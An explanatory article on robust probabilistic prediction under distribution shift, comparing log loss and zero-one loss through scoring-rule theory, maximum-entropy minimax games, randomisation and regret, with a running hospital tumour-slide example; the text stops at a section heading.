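# Logarithmic loss and zero-one loss in robust probabilistic prediction under distribution shift

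## The forecasting problem and the two losses

A probabilistic prediction assigns a probability to each possible outcome, for example a 90% chance of rain tomorrow or a 3% chance that a tissue sample contains a tumour. Machine-learning models learn to make such predictions from past examples, but people often use them on cases from a different distribution than the one that produced the training data. This difference is called distribution shift. In robust prediction, which is one response to it, the forecaster specifies a set of distributions that could plausibly apply and picks the prediction whose largest expected loss over that set is smallest.

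The form of this prediction depends on the loss function, the rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Two of the most common are logarithmic loss (log loss), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and zero-one loss, which is one for a wrong label and zero for a right one. The penalty for a confident mistake is at most one under zero-one loss but has no upper limit under log loss, which explains much of the difference between the two.

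### A model that moves to another hospital

Suppose a hospital trains a model to read microscope slides. The input x is a slide, the label y is "tumour" or "no tumour", and the model returns a forecast q, where q(y) is the probability it gives to label y. The hospital's patients, scanners and staining methods determine the training distribution. A second hospital adopts the model, but its slides follow a different distribution, called the target distribution, perhaps because it sees more tumours or older patients, or stains its tissue differently.

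Moves like this can make predictions much worse. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes almost exactly this case. Four standard image models were trained to detect metastases on slides from four hospitals, then tested on slides from a fifth with a different staining protocol. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, dropped by 7% on average. Their Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 22% higher (lower is better). On other institutions' images, the chest X-ray models in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still caught most of the sick patients but raised many more false alarms, and no model design performed consistently well. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026)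 reports that models built on health records lose performance between institutions so regularly that some studies now consider testing at the original site alone inadequate.

A model's performance can drop at the second hospital even if the model hasn't learned anything false. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separates new patients who resemble the development data from those who do not. Four hospitals showed a gap between internal and external performance. Among patients who resembled the development data, the gap remained more pronounced at one hospital, which suggests that the model was less reliable there than expected from its internal results. At the other three, a different mix of patients may account for more of the drop.

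Standard supervised learning, or empirical risk minimisation, does not account for the second hospital. It picks the forecasting rule with the smallest average loss on the n training cases, (1/n) Σ ℓ(q, yᵢ), where ℓ is the loss. With log loss, this is maximum likelihood estimation, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in their review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the method recovers the probability of each label given the input at the first hospital. The training average cannot show whether that probability still holds at the second.

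The robust alternative needs an uncertainty set, the set U of distributions that the predictor might meet in use. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, write the problem as

min over q of max over P in U of E_P[ℓ(q, y)],

where E_P is the average under distribution P. If the target distribution does belong to U, the value of this expression is a ceiling on the expected loss in use. If it lies outside, there is no such guarantee. Their own set holds the distribution of inputs fixed and contains every distribution whose average features stay close to the training averages, with a margin based on the spread of the training sample. That margin allows for the luck of the draw at the first hospital. A new staining method could move the averages a good deal further, so anyone who wants protection against the move needs a wider set, and has to get its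 width from something other than the spread of the old data.

### Three charges for one forecast

Suppose q assigns a slide probability 0.9 of tumour and 0.1 of no tumour, and the tissue turns out to be healthy. One could record any of three losses, which people confuse because their names are similar.

Log loss applies to the reported probability itself. It equals −ln q(y), which here is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Machine-learning papers usually call it cross-entropy.

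Zero-one loss on the top label first turns the forecast into a decision by picking the label with the higher probability. Here that label is tumour, which is wrong, so the loss is 1. The loss would be the same whether the forecast gave tumour a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

Zero-one loss on a randomised prediction applies to a model that draws its label at random from its forecast, here naming tumour with probability 0.9 and no tumour with probability 0.1. This slide has no tumour, so the model's chance of error is 1 − q(y) = 0.9. Bondugula and colleagues point out that this quantity equals the mean absolute error, which is the distance between the forecast probability and the outcome when the two labels are coded 0 and 1.

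The formula 1 − q(y) causes most of the trouble because it can be read in two ways. It is the error rate of a model that predicts by drawing a label at random from q. It can also be used to penalize a reported probability without drawing a label, but it then encourages forecasters to report probabilities more extreme than they believe.

The two formulas that use the probability of the true label hardly differ when that probability is high. At q(y) = 0.9 log loss is 0.105 and randomised zero-one loss is 0.1. They part company as the forecast gets worse:

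| Probability given to the true label | Log loss (nats) | Randomised zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

If q is the probability assigned to the true label, each tenfold decrease in q adds 2.30 nats to the log loss. Under randomised zero-one loss, a decrease from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 0.009. The increases differ because log loss has slope −1/q, which is −1,000 at q = 0.001, while randomised zero-one loss has a constant slope of −1. Raising q from 0.001 to 0.002 reduces log loss by 0.69 nats, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1, but reduces randomised zero-one loss by only 0.001.

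Log loss is infinite at q = 0. One such case makes the average loss over a test set of 10,000 slides infinite, even if the model gave the right label probability 1 on all the others. Suppose the labels are tumour types and one rare type never appeared at the first hospital. Even a model that simply predicts the training frequencies gives that type probability zero, so its loss is infinite on the first patient at the second hospital who has it. Worst-case log loss is also infinite if a forecast gives probability zero to a label that is possible under any distribution in U, so a forecaster judged by worst-case log loss must give every such label some probability. Under zero-one loss, the loss is at most 1 when a forecast of zero is wrong, so ruling a label out can be sensible.

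Practitioners often avoid unbounded logarithmic loss by truncating every forecast to an interval such as 0.001 to 0.999. The largest possible loss on a single case is then 6.91 nats, but the loss is about 0.001 nats instead of zero on each case where the model could have been certain and right.

### Honest probabilities and best guesses

Suppose the forecaster knows the true probability p of a tumour and must choose a forecast q. Waghmare and Ziegel recount that in 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for a score that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly. A score is now called *proper* if reporting q = p gives an expected loss at least as low as any other report, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a higher expected loss.

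Log loss is strictly proper. With two labels, its expected value is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The derivative with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is the minimum. The result holds for any number of labels. Waghmare and Ziegel state that the expected loss of another forecast exceeds the minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

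Randomised zero-one loss, by contrast, has expected value p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q − 2pq. This is a straight line in q with slope 1 − 2p, so it is lowest at an endpoint. The best q is 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it. A forecaster whose reported probabilities are penalised by 1 − q(y) therefore does best by claiming certainty, however uncertain they are, so the penalty is not proper.

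With p = 0.9 the expected charges work out as follows.

| Forecast for the likelier label | Expected log loss (nats) | Expected error, label drawn from q | Expected error, top label named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.362 | 0.260 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.180 | 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.100 | 0.100 |

In the log-loss column, lowering the forecast from 0.9 to 0.8 adds about 0.04 nats, while raising it to 0.99 adds about 0.14. A forecast of 0.999 does no better than an uninformed forecast of 0.5, whose expected log loss is 0.693. A forecaster who is unsure of p therefore has some reason to forecast closer to 0.5, though how much closer depends on which other values p could take.

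The middle column shows the expected error from drawing labels at their true rates. If tumours occur in 90% of cases and a model predicts tumour at random 90% of the time, it errs with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Always predicting tumour gives an error of 10%. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) state in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* that, against a known distribution, a randomised choice is optimal only if it puts all its weight on the most probable label, or on several labels tied for most probable. Randomising therefore can't reduce the expected error when p is known, so any case for it has to come from doubt about p.

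The last column is constant because naming the top label gives the same error for every forecast above one half. Zero-one loss is therefore proper but not strictly proper as a score for reported probabilities. Reporting honest probabilities minimizes expected loss, but so does exaggerating them.

### The uncertainty that remains

Even the best forecast has a positive expected loss when the outcome is uncertain. Grünwald and Dawid call this smallest achievable expected loss the generalised entropy of the distribution, and each loss function has its own. For log loss it is the Shannon entropy,

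H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y),

and for zero-one loss it is 1 minus the largest probability, the error rate of someone who always names the likeliest label. For a fair coin the two values are 0.693 and 0.5. With p = 0.9 they are 0.325 and 0.1.

The two entropies measure uncertainty differently. Suppose three possible diagnoses have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one patient, and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for another. Zero-one entropy is 0.5 for both patients, because predicting the first diagnosis is wrong half the time. Shannon entropy is 0.693 nats for the first patient and 1.040 for the second, who has three possible diagnoses rather than two. Unlikely outcomes also contribute more to Shannon entropy. When one of two outcomes has probability 0.99, zero-one entropy is 0.01, but Shannon entropy is 0.056 nats, of which 0.046 comes from the less likely outcome. These differences affect robust prediction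 because, under broad conditions, the distribution in U with the largest entropy has a best response that is also the minimax prediction, as Grünwald and Dawid prove.

### Which loss suits which use

Sometimes the use of the forecast determines which loss is appropriate. Grünwald and Dawid give data compression and gambling as problems where log loss is clearly appropriate. In compression, a code that gives outcome y a codeword of k binary digits corresponds to a forecast of q(y) = 2⁻ᵏ. The codeword's length is therefore −log₂ q(y), which is log loss measured in bits. An outcome with forecast probability 1/8 takes three digits, and an outcome with probability zero has no codeword.

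In the gambling problem, known as Kelly gambling after John Kelly, a bettor repeatedly divides all their money among the outcomes in the proportions q. If y occurs, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by q(y) times the odds offered on y, so the logarithm of wealth changes by ln q(y) plus a term that depends only on the odds. A lower log loss therefore means faster growth. A bettor who puts nothing on the outcome that occurs goes bankrupt, so an infinite log loss is appropriate here.

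The diagnostic model is a less obvious case, because whoever builds it may not know what others will do with its output. One clinic might order a cheap follow-up scan at a 2% chance of tumour, while another might operate only above 60%. Suppose a clinic with threshold c acts whenever the forecast exceeds c, and suppose a missed tumour costs it 1 − c and a needless intervention costs it c. (With these costs, c is exactly the point at which acting becomes worthwhile.) A patient with a tumour who received forecast q goes untreated at every clinic whose threshold lies above q. Now add up the costs over all thresholds, with weight 1/(c(1 − c)) on each:

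∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c) × 1/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ from q to 1 of (1/c) dc = −ln q.

The sum is log loss. This is an instance of a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish, which represents every proper score for two outcomes as a weighted mixture of such simple decisions. Zero-one loss on the top label puts all the weight on the clinic with threshold one half. Log loss covers every threshold between 0 and 1 and weights them evenly on the log-odds scale, so thresholds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 count for about as much in total as those between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

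In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) object, in a medical setting, that log loss puts a lot of weight on decisions nobody makes. They describe log loss as an average of accuracy over different rates of disease, spread evenly in log odds, and agree with earlier critics that the range is too broad to be clinically useful. They propose asking experts for lower and upper bounds on how common the disease could be, and averaging only between those bounds. This gives a clipped version of log loss, which still rewards good probabilities where decisions depend on them but no longer has an unlimited penalty.

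They object more strongly to accuracy, which is 1 minus the zero-one loss, because it ignores the probability once the model has chosen a label, counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, and reflects performance in use only if the test data resemble the cases met there. Zero-one loss is the right measure when someone must make a single choice, both errors are equally bad and nobody will consult the probability afterwards. Sorting scanned letters by postcode comes close to meeting these conditions, but cancer diagnosis doesn't if a missed tumour is worse than a second appointment. Accuracy also depends on the population. A rule that always answers "no tumour" is 99% accurate where 1% of patients have a tumour and 90% accurate where 10% do.

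A more theoretical argument for log loss applies when the use of the forecasts is unknown. Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, considers an algorithm that forecasts a long series of yes-or-no labels one at a time. The algorithm is optimal for the series if its total loss never exceeds that of an ideal predictor with unlimited computing time by more than some fixed amount. Vovk proves that an algorithm that is optimal under log loss is also optimal under any other computable proper loss that meets a convexity condition called mixability, such as the Brier score or the spherical score. An algorithm can be optimal under either of these two scores without being optimal under log loss, so log loss is in this sense the most selective.

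A simplified version of his counterexample shows why. Suppose every label in the series is 0, and the algorithm gives label 1 the probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, so its forecasts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These forecasts follow Laplace's rule of succession, an old recipe for estimating a probability from a run of identical outcomes. The Brier losses are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and their sum stays below 0.65, so the algorithm counts as optimal under the Brier score. The log losses add up to ln(T + 1) after T steps, which is 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million, and grows without limit. An ideal predictor would soon have learned that the label is always 0. The algorithm's slowness to become certain keeps adding to its total log loss but soon adds almost nothing to its total Brier loss. With other forecasts, the shortfall under log loss can grow almost as fast as the square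 root of T while the algorithm still counts as optimal under the Brier score.

Vovk concludes that people who compare prediction algorithms should prefer log loss, though he acknowledges that state-of-the-art algorithms often have infinite average log loss on large test sets and that some researchers find this unfair. His theorem has two limits that matter under distribution shift. It applies to scores for reported probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer log loss to zero-one loss when the task is to name one label. It also concerns algorithms that are optimal for the series at hand, and a model just deployed at a new hospital probably isn't one. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so they want the score to be chosen to suit the application.

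Vovk also shows that if all forecasts stay between ε and 1 − ε for some fixed positive ε, the smooth losses in his comparison agree on which algorithms are optimal. A researcher who truncates forecasts in the usual way therefore loses the extra selectivity of log loss.

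## Preparing for the worst case: when a cautious forecast pays

Grünwald and Dawid base their theory on a game between a forecaster, who wants the smallest worst-case loss, and an opponent who wants that loss to be large. They call the opponent Nature, a name for whatever determines the target distribution. The forecaster picks a forecast q, and Nature picks a distribution P from the uncertainty set U. The game is zero-sum because Nature gains exactly the expected loss that the forecaster incurs.

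The opponent, Nature, is a device for working out how badly each forecast could do. Using it does not require believing that a hospital's patients are trying to make the software fail. In Grünwald and Dawid's set-up, the forecaster and Nature move at the same time, and Nature's choice does not depend on the forecast.

### Who moves first

Suppose Nature had to reveal P before the forecaster chose. The forecaster would then give the best forecast for P and pay its entropy H(P), so Nature would do best to reveal the member of U with the largest entropy. If instead the forecaster had to reveal q first, Nature would pick the worst P for that forecast, and the forecaster would do best with the minimax forecast. Moving last is never a disadvantage, so

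max over P in U of H(P) ≤ min over q of max over P in U of E_P[ℓ(q, y)].

Grünwald and Dawid look for conditions that make the two sides equal. They do so by finding a saddle point, a pair (P\*, q\*) in which q\* is a best forecast for P\* and P\* is a worst distribution for q\*. If such a pair exists, then for every P in U

H(P) ≤ E_P[ℓ(q\*, y)] ≤ E_P\*[ℓ(q\*, y)] = H(P\*).

The left inequality holds because H(P) is the lowest expected loss that any forecast can reach under P, and the right one holds because P\* is the worst distribution for q\*. So P\* has the largest entropy in U, and the expected loss of q\* never exceeds H(P\*). No other forecast can guarantee a lower expected loss, since every forecast has an expected loss of at least H(P\*) under P\*. To find a robust forecast, one can therefore look for the distribution in U with the largest entropy and then for a forecast that minimizes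 expected loss under it.

### Log loss and the most uncertain distribution

Suppose a clinic records each patient after treatment as worse (−1), unchanged (0) or better (+1). A forecaster has to predict outcomes at a new clinic and knows only that the average score there will be 0.3. U then contains every distribution over the three outcomes with that average. For example, 70% of patients could be unchanged and 30% better, or 35% could be worse and 65% better.

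For problems like this, Grünwald and Dawid use an equalizer rule, a forecast with the same expected loss under every distribution in U. They try forecasts of the form q(x) = exp(α₀ + α₁x), because the log loss is then −α₀ − α₁x, which is linear in x. The expected loss therefore depends only on the average of x, which is 0.3 for every distribution in U.

The constants α₀ and α₁ must make the probabilities sum to 1 and give q an average of 0.3. The resulting probabilities are 0.195 for worse, 0.310 for unchanged and 0.495 for better. The log losses for the three outcomes are 1.636, 1.170 and 0.704, which fall in equal steps of 0.466. The expected loss is therefore 1.170 − 0.3 × 0.466 = 1.030 nats at any clinic whose average is 0.3.

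This q has the largest entropy in U because its entropy is 1.030, and the entropy of any P in U is at most the expected loss of q under P, which is also 1.030.

The forecast q is also the robust forecast. Since q belongs to U, it could be the true distribution, and any other forecast would then have an expected loss above 1.030 because log loss is strictly proper. Every other forecast therefore has a worst-case expected loss above 1.030, while q's is exactly 1.030. This argument also covers forecasts outside U, so it proves that the best forecast lies in U without assuming it. A forecaster who ignored the average and gave each outcome probability one third would lose ln 3 = 1.099 nats, so knowing the average lowers the worst-case expected loss by 0.069 nats.

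The same reasoning works for continuous outcomes. If the forecaster knows only that a measurement has mean 0 and variance 1, the robust density forecast is the standard normal curve. Its log loss at an outcome x is a constant plus x²/2, so the expected loss is about 1.419 nats under every distribution with that mean and variance. Grünwald and Dawid point out that this includes distributions that look nothing like a bell curve, such as one that gives −1 and +1 probability one half each.

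Sometimes a forecaster knows a range for the average and not its exact value, or has some other kind of constraint. For log loss with finitely many outcomes, the result still holds as long as U is closed and convex, which means that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. Let P\* be the member with the largest entropy and P any other member, and mix a small share λ of P into P\*. The mixture belongs to U, so its entropy can't exceed H(P\*), and the slope of the entropy at λ = 0 can't be positive. Differentiating Shannon entropy gives this slope as

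−Σ p(y) ln p\*(y) − H(P\*),

which is the expected log loss of the forecast p\* under P, minus H(P\*). The loss of p\* under P is therefore at most H(P\*), though it need not be the same for every P. If p\* gave probability zero to an outcome that P allows, the slope would be infinite, which is impossible.

Convexity matters because the most uncertain member of a non-convex set can be a poor forecast. Suppose the probability of a tumour at the new hospital is either 0.1 or 0.9. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.325 nats, but a forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 2.083 nats if the true probability is 0.1. Adding all mixtures of the two distributions to the set solves this problem. It doesn't change any forecast's worst-case expected loss, because the expected loss under a mixture is an average of the losses under its parts. The set then runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and its most uncertain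 member, 0.5, is the robust forecast, with an expected loss of 0.693 nats.

The forecast with the best worst-case score can be hard to compute even when its form is known. In *Distributionally Robust Probabilistic Prediction for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Xu and He (2024) look for this forecast under the log score for systems that change over time with some randomness, such as robots. Their uncertainty set allows for errors in the model of the system's motion and in the mean and covariance of the noise. They find the exact optimum intractable, so they derive two approximate predictors and bound how far these fall short of it. They also acknowledge that a forecaster with no evidence about the right set may have to choose it subjectively.

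### Zero-one loss and the problem of ties

Entropy and robustness are linked for many losses besides log loss. Grünwald and Dawid prove that when there are finitely many outcomes, the loss is bounded and U is closed and convex, the game has the same value whichever player moves first. If there are also finitely many labels, a robust choice exists as long as the forecaster may pick the label at random. Zero-one loss meets these conditions. Log loss has no upper bound, so they cover it with separate theorems.

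Under zero-one loss, finding the most uncertain distribution may not be enough to identify a robust prediction. Suppose the two labels are "tumour" and "no tumour", and U contains every distribution over them. The most uncertain distribution gives each label probability one half, so every way of choosing a label has an expected error of 0.5 and is a best response to it. Only choosing by a fair coin flip is robust, because its expected error is 0.5 under every distribution in U, while always predicting the same label has a worst-case error of 1.

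The same difficulty arises with three labels in the follow-up clinic example. Among distributions with average 0.3, the one with the largest zero-one entropy assigns probability 0.133 to "worse" and 0.433 each to "unchanged" and "better". The robust forecast must be a best response to this distribution, so it never names "worse", but because the other two labels are tied, this condition doesn't determine how often to name each. Grünwald and Dawid choose the probabilities that again make the loss linear in x, which are 1/3 for "unchanged" and 2/3 for "better".

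This lottery has an error of 1 for a patient who got worse, 2/3 for one who is unchanged and 1/3 for one who is better. Its expected error is 2/3 − 0.3/3 = 0.567 under every distribution in U. An even lottery between "unchanged" and "better" has the same expected error under the most uncertain distribution, but its error rises to 0.675 if 35% of patients are worse and 65% are better. The best fixed label is "better", with a worst-case error of 0.7.

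The log-loss forecast shifts a little with every change in the average, while the zero-one lottery stays at 1/3 and 2/3 for every average strictly between 0 and 0.5. Once the average reaches 0.5, always naming "better" is robust.

### A training probability of 0.9

In the hospital slides example, suppose 90% of slides at the first hospital show a tumour, and the forecaster has no other information. The probability p of a tumour may be different at the second hospital, but the forecaster assumes it lies in some range.

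Under log loss the robust forecast is the value in the range closest to one half, because that's where the entropy is largest.

| Range for p | Robust forecast | Its worst-case log loss | Worst-case log loss of 0.9 | Its log loss if p stays at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.362 |
| 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.984 | 0.551 |
| 0.4 to 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.424 | 0.693 |
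| 0.1 to 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 2.083 | 0.693 |

Even a modest range changes the forecast. If p could fall to 0.6, the forecaster should report 0.6, although a tumour is more likely than not at every value in the range. The lower forecast reduces the loss on slides without tumours, each of which adds 2.30 nats under a forecast of 0.9 but only 0.92 under a forecast of 0.6.

Zero-one loss gives a different pattern.

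| Range for p | Robust choice | Its worst-case error | Worst-case error of always naming "tumour" | Its error if p stays at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.95 | name "tumour" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 to 0.95 | name "tumour" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.95 | toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.95 | toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If the forecaster names "tumour" with probability q, the expected error is p + q − 2pq, which one can rewrite as

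1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

When every p in the range is above one half, a larger q lowers the error, so the forecaster should name "tumour" every time. When the range has values on both sides of one half, any q other than 1/2 gives an error above 1/2 for some p, so the fair coin is the unique robust choice. With two labels, then, a cautious forecast helps under zero-one loss only if the range has values on both sides of one half. Once the lowest possible p falls below one half, the best choice switches from always naming "tumour" to tossing a fair coin, but the gain is small at first. If the lowest possible p is 0.49, the coin reduces the worst-case error from 0.51 to 0.50.

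### What the caution costs

A robust forecast sacrifices accuracy if the shift never happens. When p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.95, the robust forecast under log loss is 0.5. If p is still 0.9, that forecast has an average loss of 0.693 nats, compared with 0.325 for a forecast of 0.9. Under zero-one loss, choosing the label by a fair coin flip is wrong half the time, while always predicting the more likely label is wrong one time in ten.

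Like insurance, a cautious forecast accepts a higher loss in the unshifted case to reduce the loss in the worst case. Under log loss, it adds 0.368 nats in the unshifted case and removes 0.731 nats in the worst case, about twice as much. Under zero-one loss, the coin raises the unshifted error by 0.4 and lowers the worst-case error by only 0.1. Even if p could fall to 0.1, the two changes would only be equal, at 0.4 each.

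The robust forecast can also help when conditions are much better than the worst case. A forecast of 0.5 has a lower expected log loss than a forecast of 0.9 whenever p is below about 0.73. Under zero-one loss, the coin beats the label "tumour" only when p is below 0.5, and then the label "no tumour" does even better. The coin is therefore the best choice only when p is one half. It helps only a forecaster who doesn't know which side of one half p is on and wants the worst-case guarantee.

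### What a lottery adds

Log loss never gives a forecaster a reason to draw a forecast by lot. Suppose the forecaster hesitates between giving the true outcome probability q₁ and giving it q₂. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality

−ln(½q₁ + ½q₂) ≤ ½(−ln q₁) + ½(−ln q₂).

Under log loss, reporting the average of two forecasts is at least as good as tossing a coin to choose between them, whichever outcome occurs. The same is therefore true under every P and in the worst case. If the two forecasts for a tumour are 0.9 and 0.1, the coin toss has an expected loss of 1.204 nats for either outcome, while reporting 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats. A forecaster scored by log loss can express all their doubt in the reported probability, so randomizing doesn't help.

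A forecaster who has to name a label can choose it by lottery. Always naming the same label corresponds to q = 0 or q = 1, and a lottery corresponds to a value in between. The lottery's expected error is the weighted average of the two labels' errors. By Grünwald and Dawid's Corollary 3.1, a lottery gains nothing when p is known, but it can lower the worst-case expected error because the two labels do badly under different distributions. If p is between 0.4 and 0.95, for example, "tumour" does worst at 0.4 and "no tumour" does worst at 0.95.

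This benefit requires Nature to choose p without seeing how the coin lands. Nature can know that the forecaster will toss a fair coin, since the error is still one half for every p. But if Nature sees the result first, it will choose 0.4 after "tumour", for an error of 0.6, and 0.95 after "no tumour", for an error of 0.95. The average error is then 0.775, which is worse than the 0.6 that the forecaster could guarantee by always predicting "tumour".

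An ordinary shift, such as a change in the mix of patients at a hospital, doesn't depend on the random number the software draws, so no precautions are needed to keep the draw hidden. But someone trying to get a forged document past an automatic check can exploit the randomness if they can resubmit the document until a draw goes their way.

Expected loss also doesn't reflect how errors cluster. If p is 0.4 and the forecaster tosses one coin for the whole hospital, either 40% or 60% of the slides get the wrong label. If the forecaster tosses a coin for each slide instead, close to 50% of a large batch get the wrong label. The expected error is the same in both cases, but a hospital manager would probably not see them as equivalent.

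### Should a rational forecaster randomise?

There is a respectable argument that diagnosing a patient by coin toss is absurd. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard describes a driver at an empty crossing who wants to drive past the stop sign but worries that a patrol officer may be watching. On a familiar view from Bayesian decision theory, the driver should take whichever option looks better, and may rationally let a coin decide only if stopping and driving on look equally attractive.

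Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, makes a more sweeping objection in *Worse Than Random* (2008). He argues that if adding randomness improves a procedure, some step of it must have been doing worse than random, and that anyone who knows this can usually design a better one without randomness. His example is a lock with 160,000 combinations. A program that repeatedly tries 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it. Guessing at random works much better, but trying the combinations in order works better still because it never repeats a failed attempt. It takes about 80,000 attempts on average and at most 160,000, while random guessing takes about 160,000 on average and has no upper limit.

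In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a neural network sees 70 blue cards and 30 red ones and predicts blue with probability 90%. The programmer shuffles in extra cards, blue or red at random, until the prediction drops to 70%. The forecast is now right, but he explains that this is only because the noise weakens the data enough to offset a training method that reacts too strongly to it. If the cards came in a pattern, such as seven blue followed by three red, the noise could hide it. He would correct the training method and keep the data clean. This agrees with the Jensen argument, since a forecaster under log loss who wants a less extreme probability can report one directly.

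Yudkowsky allows two kinds of exception. Randomness can defeat an intelligent adversary who would otherwise predict one's choice, and it can take less computation than finding the best choice. In a follow-up, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, he says that when he reads that a randomised version of an algorithm performs better, he checks the mathematics for something stupid in the unrandomised version or a hidden drawback in the randomised one. A commenter there adds that the unrandomised version does badly only if an adversarial environment supplies a problem that exploits its fixed choices.

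Others disagree. In the discussion under MinibearRex's *Seq Rerun Worse Than Random*, one reader replied that for some problems a randomised algorithm provably outperforms every deterministic one. Such proofs usually compare worst cases, however, so they need not persuade someone who rejects worst-case reasoning. *The Power of Noise*, an essay on a debate between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, agrees with Aaronson that randomness can help. It also rejects the suggestion that their disagreement is only about the meaning of words.

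Randomness can also help when there is no adversary. Suppose two copies of a program cannot communicate or tell themselves apart, and each must output 0 or 1. They win only if their outputs differ. Copies of a deterministic program give the same output and always lose, while copies that each toss a coin win half the time. Randomness helps here because the copies cannot coordinate, which has little to do with a shift in the data.

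Under distribution shift, the disagreement is mostly about whether the forecaster can put weights on the possible values of p. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that p has stayed at 0.9 and a 20% chance that it has fallen to 0.4. The overall probability of a tumour is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so naming "tumour" has an expected error of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the coin. For any weights, naming the label with the higher overall probability does at least as well as the coin. The coin is better only for a forecaster who won't rely on any weights and wants an error guarantee of 0.5 rather than 0.6.

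Yudkowsky's exception for adversaries therefore covers a forger who studies the checking software, but it doesn't obviously cover a hospital that has changed its staining method. There, knowing something about the likely direction of the shift would probably help more than the coin.

### Minimax and new evidence

Grünwald and Dawid describe their aim as mathematical. They don't recommend minimax or maximum entropy, and they warn that minimax methods have problems of their own. In the tables above, for example, the lowest value in the range determines the log-loss forecast as long as that value is at least one half. A forecaster who extends the range from 0.6 down to 0.5 must lower the forecast from 0.6 to 0.5, even if they consider values below 0.6 extremely unlikely. The minimax forecast depends only on which distributions are in the set, not on how likely each one is.

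They also warn that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, and that the conflict carries over to other losses. They report that a referee said they had not resolved the problem but had "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality".

Such a conflict can arise in the follow-up clinic. Before seeing a patient, the log-loss forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.195 to "worse", 0.310 to "unchanged" and 0.495 to "better". If the forecaster then learns that the patient did not get worse, Bayesian updating drops the first outcome and rescales the other two, so the probability of "better" becomes 0.495/(0.310 + 0.495) ≈ 0.61.

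But the forecaster could instead update every distribution in U and solve the minimax problem again. If a fraction a of patients at the new clinic got worse, then a fraction a + 0.3 got better, and the probability of better among those who did not get worse is (a + 0.3)/(1 − a). This ranges from 0.3, when a is 0, to 1, when a is 0.35. The range includes 0.5, so the new robust forecast is 0.5.

The same assumptions and evidence give the forecaster two answers, 0.614 and 0.5. Log loss on the full outcome equals the loss on whether the patient got worse plus, for patients who did not, the loss on whether they got better. The original robust plan minimises the worst case of that total in advance, which commits the forecaster to 0.614 at the later step. A forecaster who starts afresh at that step prefers 0.5.

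*The Relation of Bias with Risk in Empirically Constrained Inferences* (Sakthivadivel, 2025) cites the physicist Edwin Jaynes for the claim that maximum entropy is consistent with Bayes' rule, but does not prove it. The paper's own results assume a smooth convex loss, so they do not cover zero-one loss. In the clinic example, a forecaster can follow Bayes' rule by keeping the forecast at 0.614. This gives a weaker guarantee once the news has arrived, with a worst-case log loss of 0.813 nats, compared with 0.693 for a forecast of 0.5.

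## Regret: judging a forecast against the best one available

When p, the probability of a tumour, can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.95, the forecaster who minimises worst-case log loss reports 0.5, because the worst case is a hospital where exactly half the slides show a tumour. Even someone who knew p would have an expected loss of 0.693 nats there. A forecast of 0.6 would add only 0.020 nats at that hospital and would save 0.162 nats at one where p is 0.95, but its worst-case loss is higher, so the forecaster still reports 0.5.

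The forecaster could instead minimise the largest regret, which is the expected loss of a forecast minus that of the best forecast for the same distribution. Regret excludes the loss that no forecast could avoid. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that minimising worst-case loss does not guarantee low regret under every distribution in the set. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, note that this can happen when the unavoidable loss differs between distributions. According to *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (2024), researchers in supervised learning have mostly used regret to evaluate models and rarely to train them.

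### Regret under each loss

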